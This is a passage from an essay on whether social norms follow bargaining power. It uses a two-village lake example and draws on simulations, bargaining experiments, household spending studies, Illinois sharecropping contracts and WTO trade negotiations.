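With no fallback, she asks for 4, the fisher from B keeps asking for 6, and the pattern never changes. With a fallback of 4, she loses very little in a clash, so she asks for 5. The fisher from B then has to adjust to demands that clash with his own. If she happens to ask for 6 a few times while he is adjusting, they can end up at the opposite norm, where she gets 6 and he gets 4. He learns from the change in her behaviour that her fallback produces, so she doesn't have to threaten him.

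In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) applied models of this sort to academics dividing the work and credit for a joint project. A professor usually loses little if a collaboration fails, while a graduate student's career may depend on it. According to O'Connor's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, they gave one group an advantage in three ways: a better result when bargaining failed, more income from other sources, or a better option outside bargaining. Each made the advantaged group more likely to end up with a favourable norm, or at least less likely to end up with a bad one.

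The effect of other income is surprising because Nash's solution doesn't depend on it. Income that a party receives with or without a deal raises its fallback and its utility from every agreement by the same amount, so its gains from agreeing don't change. Other income can still matter in a model of learning, probably because people who have it are under less pressure to adapt.

Members of a real group don't all have the same fallback, so LaCroix and O'Connor simulated two groups of equal size and gave a higher fallback to a few members of one. That whole group became more likely to end up with the larger share. In a population of ten, one powerful member was enough to produce the effect. People in the other group learned to be careful with the powerful members, then treated everyone else in the powerful members' group the same way. If one family in A owned the pond, its neighbours might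 therefore do better at the lake too, even though they would have nothing to live on if the talks failed.

The effect requires people to generalise from one member of a group to another. When everyone had a permanent partner from the start, only the powerful members gained. When people dealt with many partners for 100 rounds before settling with one, 90% of the most powerful members ended up demanding the high share, as did 31% of the ordinary members of their group, about twice as many as if nobody had been powerful. Even when both groups had the same number of powerful members, the group whose powerful members were seen more often by the other group gained an advantage.

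LaCroix and O'Connor accept that their models are probably too simple to capture important parts of how norms work. Their agents keep to a division because they expect others to, and they don't blame each other for taking too much. The models are therefore better evidence about which habits can take hold than about how people would defend them.

### The size of a group

Group size can also influence a norm independently of votes and fallbacks. If all 1,000 villagers in A and B meet at random, about 70% of an A villager's dealings are with people from B, while only about 30% of a B villager's dealings are with people from A. A's people therefore learn how to behave towards B more than twice as fast as B's people learn how to behave towards A.

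Learning fast can be a disadvantage. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still adapt. Bruner (2019) argued that a majority can gain from learning slowly in the same way, because the minority learns to accept a small share before the majority learns to offer a larger one.

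Whether this happens depends on which demands are possible. In O'Connor's model, agents divide a total of 10, and each can ask for 5, a low amount, or 10 minus that low amount. Suppose the low demand is 4 and opponents start out choosing among the three demands at random. Asking for 4 always brings 4, while asking for 6 brings 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average. Fast learners are therefore drawn towards the low demand, and the majority learns to ask for more. If the low demand is 2, it always brings 2, while asking for 8 brings about 2.7 on average, so fast learners are drawn towards the high demand. In her simulations, the minority tended to do worse when the low demand was 3 or more. The effect reversed when the low demand was 1 or 2, but it was weaker because most of those populations ended up sharing equally.

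When O'Connor made agents risk-averse, by assuming that they value extra units less the more they already have, the minority tended to do worse, even when the low demand was 2. She cites a survey which found that people with fewer assets are more averse to risk, so a poor minority may do worse than a rich one. Distrust had a similar effect in a population that was 90% majority, with a low demand of 3. As agents became more likely to make the high demand the first time they met someone from the other group, the proportion of runs in which the majority ended up with the larger share rose from 20% to about 85%.

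The emergence of minority disadvantage is easier to show in computer simulations than among people, but it has some experimental support. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports 14 trials in which a total of 112 participants, divided into a larger and a smaller group, repeatedly played a bargaining game. People in the minority received less, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers call the results suggestive, which seems right for a sample of this size. Minorities may not be disadvantaged in every kind of conflict. In simulations of coercive bargaining, *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) found that majorities gained in high-conflict games and minorities gained in low-conflict ones.

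On the lake, these effects could oppose each other, since A has the pond but B has more people. A researcher who knew only that the villages had settled on 50–50 couldn't tell whether power had no effect or the two advantages had cancelled out.

### Advantages won by luck and by effort

Simulated agents use any advantage they have, but real people often don't. In experiments that the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the lawyer Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, a coin toss decided which of two people would be the "controller". The controller could take $12 without the other person's consent and leave them with nothing. If the two signed an agreement, they could share $14 instead. With fallbacks of $12 and $0, Nash's solution gives the controller $13 and the other person $1. Most pairs split the $14 equally, so the controller received $5 less than she could have taken alone.

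Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that people didn't think winning a coin toss gave them a right to a larger share. In a second study, published in 1985, some pairs played a simple game of skill to decide who would be controller, and the experimenter told some controllers that they had earned the position. Equal splits were much less common when controllers had both won the game and been told they had earned their position. Most of these controllers insisted on at least as much as they could have taken on their own.

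This suggests that how people came by an advantage affects whether they use it. A's villagers might press for 70 if they had dug the pond themselves, but feel embarrassed to if it were a natural spring. This doesn't show that the winners deserved more. Being good at a short parlour game is partly luck too, and the experimenter had told them what to think about it. The participants also bargained face to face over small sums, and people find it harder to take $12 from someone across the table than from a village across a lake.

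Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their fallbacks, then bargain through either simultaneous demands or free-form negotiation. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left her worse off than no agreement. Although participants had earned their fallbacks, they still responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts. Outside options had similarly weak effects in the experiments on bargaining procedure.

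### Which contribution norms unequal groups enforce

A norm also needs people who will punish those who break it. Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl studied this in 2013 with groups of three who could put money into a common fund that benefited everyone. In some groups all three members were alike, while in others one member started with more money or gained more from every unit in the fund. In some sessions, members could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed.

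Contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group when there was no punishment. Punishment raised them considerably, and different kinds of group enforced different norms. When the rules allowed richer members to contribute more, they generally had to, roughly in proportion to what they had. Members who gained more from the fund didn't have to contribute more than the others, although they ended up with higher earnings.

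Suppose each of three members starts with 20 units and contributes everything to a shared fund. If each unit in the fund pays 0.5 to two members and 0.75 to the third, the first two finish with 30 each and the third with 45. The first two could have demanded that the third bear more of the cost, perhaps by contributing less themselves. In practice, people with different interests tended to enforce the same norm of equal contributions, even when this led to very unequal earnings.

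These norms didn't equalise what people ended up with, but they didn't simply follow bargaining power either. Richer members had a better fallback, since they could keep their money, yet they contributed more. The groups seem to have judged fairness by what each person put in. This is a reason to expect that two villages could more easily enforce a norm about something both can see, such as how many days each person may fish, than one about how much better off everyone should be.

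The experiment lasted only an afternoon, and all members of a group had the same power to punish. If only A's people could impose fines, they might prefer a different norm. But the study shows that people will pay to uphold a norm that isn't the most profitable for them.

### What people call a good compromise

A different approach is to ask people who have nothing at stake. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, had American adults recruited online choose among three proposals from an imaginary health department. Each proposal would help three groups by different amounts, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit. One of their scenarios offered these savings in dollars:

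| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the gains favours the second proposal, while multiplying them, as Nash's solution does, favours the third. In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 37. With charts, 145 to 165 of 216 answers matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. The product also matched participants' answers better than a rule that maximised the smallest gain, and better than several versions of the sum that subtracted a penalty for inequality. OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, also preferred the product to the sum, but it was less reliable than people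 at picking the proposal that both rules favoured.

Participants favoured the product just as clearly when they saw only a chart that represented the sum as an area, so the result probably wasn't caused by the chart that represented the product as the volume of a box. A more serious limit is that only about a fifth of those who took a preliminary test on reading the charts passed, so the participants may have been unusually comfortable with numbers.

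All three groups in the study had the same number of people and the same fallback, so there was no stronger party for the product to favour. The study therefore can't show popular support for letting bargaining power shape a norm, even though the product comes from bargaining theory. Someone who preferred 51 for everybody may simply have thought that a group's first few dollars matter more than its last few. Under the same assumption, counting the villagers' interests equally gave A 30 fish and B 70.

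A study of unequal power would have to give one group a better fallback and see whether people thought that group should get more. Without such a test, the results fit the view that everyone counts equally at least as well as they fit the view that norms may reflect power.

People's judgments may also depend on what they are used to. In a 1993 experiment, Ken Binmore and three colleagues had people practise bargaining against computers that steered them towards one of several solutions, including Nash's, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the utilitarian one. The participants then bargained with each other. Moore and colleagues note that they were harder to steer towards the utilitarian solution than towards the others. When asked afterwards what would be fair, participants tended to give answers that matched what their own group had ended up doing. This fits Binmore's theory that ideas of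 fairness adjust to outcomes. It also makes approval of a long-standing norm weak evidence that the norm is just.

### Who receives the money in a household

Couples have to agree on who does the housework and what to spend money on, and either partner can refuse. Economists have therefore modelled households with Nash's solution since around 1980, using what each partner would have after a divorce as the fallback. According to LaCroix and O'Connor, this fallback is often lower for women because, on average, they earn less, are more likely to have to share their income with children, and have worse prospects of remarrying.

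In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers in cash. The reform made it possible to test whether couples simply pool their money, in which case it shouldn't matter which partner receives it. In 1997 Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared household spending before and after the change and found that families with children spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's after it.

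The result fits a bargaining model in which the fallback is an uncooperative marriage rather than divorce. Lundberg and Pollak had proposed in 1993 that this is often the relevant fallback, with each partner retreating to the tasks and spending that custom assigns to them. A divorced mother who kept the children would have received the benefit with or without the reform, so the reform did little to change what she could expect from leaving, but it did change what she had while she stayed. An uncooperative marriage is like the pond A can fish during the talks, while divorce is like the landowner's offer, which A can accept only by leaving the lake for good.

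How much of the change the reform caused is less certain. In 2005 Julie Hotchkiss pointed out that spending on women's clothing had also risen among couples without children, who received no child benefit. Some of the change may therefore have come from fashion, prices or women's growing earnings. Jennifer Ward-Batts later used more detailed records of individual households and still found changes that were hard to explain if couples pooled their income. More recent evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a Kenyan programme that randomly chose whether the husband or the wife would receive a large cash transfer, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro found few differences in how households spent the money.

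Housework is a bigger problem for the bargaining model. LaCroix and O'Connor cite research showing that women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of the housework. Under the model, a high salary should get a woman a better deal because it gives her a good fallback. Their explanation is that couples follow norms that formed between men and women as groups, when most women had worse fallbacks. If so, the norm reflects the power those groups had, perhaps a generation ago, and that can outweigh the current power of the two spouses.

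Simple models of individual bargaining would not account for such a norm, and neither would a policy based on them. Raising one woman's wage may do little to reduce her share of the housework if everyone around her still expects her to do it. Raising the wages of many women might change the expectation, but the simulations suggest this could take a long time.

### Equal vetoes in world trade

States negotiating over trade resemble villages more than couples, and their formal rules treat them as equals. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over its role in 1995, have made most decisions by consensus, meaning that a decision passes if no member present formally objects. Luxembourg's objection therefore counts as much as that of the United States.

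*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, argues that rounds of trade talks usually began on fairly equal terms, because countries would join only if they expected to gain and the agenda was vague enough to suit everyone. As the talks went on, the United States and the European Community shaped the drafts between themselves, then discussed the texts with small groups of other countries. By the time the full membership saw a text, it was difficult to change. A country could still object, but it would be blocking a large package that nearly everybody else wanted to finish.

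At the end of the Uruguay Round (1986–1994), the United States and the European Community made it harder for other countries to refuse the new trade rules. They withdrew from the old GATT and joined the new WTO, whose members had to accept almost all of its agreements together, including rules on patents and copyright that many poorer countries had resisted. A country that stayed out would have lost its legal guarantee of access to the world's two largest markets.

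The formula for the lake shows why this was so effective. Suppose A has a fallback of 40 and B has one of 20, because B can sell baskets in A's market. Nash's solution gives A 60 and B 40. If A can close its market to anyone who rejects the new norm, B's fallback drops to 0, and the solution gives A 70 and B 30. B still has the same veto, but using it now leaves B with 0 instead of 20.

Steinberg's evidence comes from documents, interviews and the order of events in one institution, so we can't know from it exactly what agreements another procedure would have produced. Poorer countries also gained something from the Uruguay Round, including a promise to phase out quotas on their textiles. And a formal veto has some value. The next round, which began at Doha in 2001, stalled largely because the biggest developing economies had the same legal rights as in the Uruguay Round but larger markets,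 which made them strong enough to refuse terms they disliked.

This is probably the clearest case of norms following power, and it shows a limit of equal procedures that voting-power indices don't capture. An index would give every WTO member the same score, even though members differed in how much they stood to lose by refusing.

### Norms that ignore power and last

Trade agreements take effect once, and negotiators fight over every clause. Many everyday norms are different, and some respond to power only very roughly. In the 1990s, Peyton Young and the economist Mary Burke studied sharecropping contracts between landowners and tenant farmers in Illinois. Nearly all the contracts used one of a few simple divisions, such as half each or two thirds for the tenant, and farms in the same area tended to use the same one whatever their soil. Soil quality varied a great deal from farm to farm,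 so one would expect the owners of better land to demand a larger share.

Shares did vary with soil quality between regions. Half each was the usual division in the north of the state, where the land is better on average, while tenants in the south usually got more. So the norm reflected bargaining power only coarsely, by region and not by individual farm. An owner of excellent land could have asked for more but risked a reputation for being unfair, and the tenant would have known what everybody else was getting.

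This fits most of the other evidence better than either extreme does. A better fallback usually helps in simulations, laboratories and trade talks. But people respond to it less than Nash's solution predicts, they respond more if they think someone earned it, and a custom can hide its effect entirely for years. The largest conflict in the evidence is between laboratory experiments, where strangers often gave up an advantage they could have used, and the WTO, where powerful members used theirs fully. State negotiators may use their advantage because they answer to people at home who won't reward generosity. Laboratory participants may also have been more generous because they didn't have to live on what they gave away.

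For the villages, the evidence supports a modest version of the contractarian claim. None of these studies shows a group keeping a norm that leaves it worse off than it would be alone, but a norm that leaves everyone better off can last even if hard bargaining would produce a different one. If the villages got used to a 50–50 split, A might keep to it for generations even though Nash's solution would give A 70.

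The simulations cannot show whether A ought to get 50 or 70, because their agents would just as readily follow a norm that gave one side 30 merely because of its label. The experiments on earned advantage and compromise do record people's moral views, or at least the views they are willing to act on, but those views may partly reflect what people are used to.
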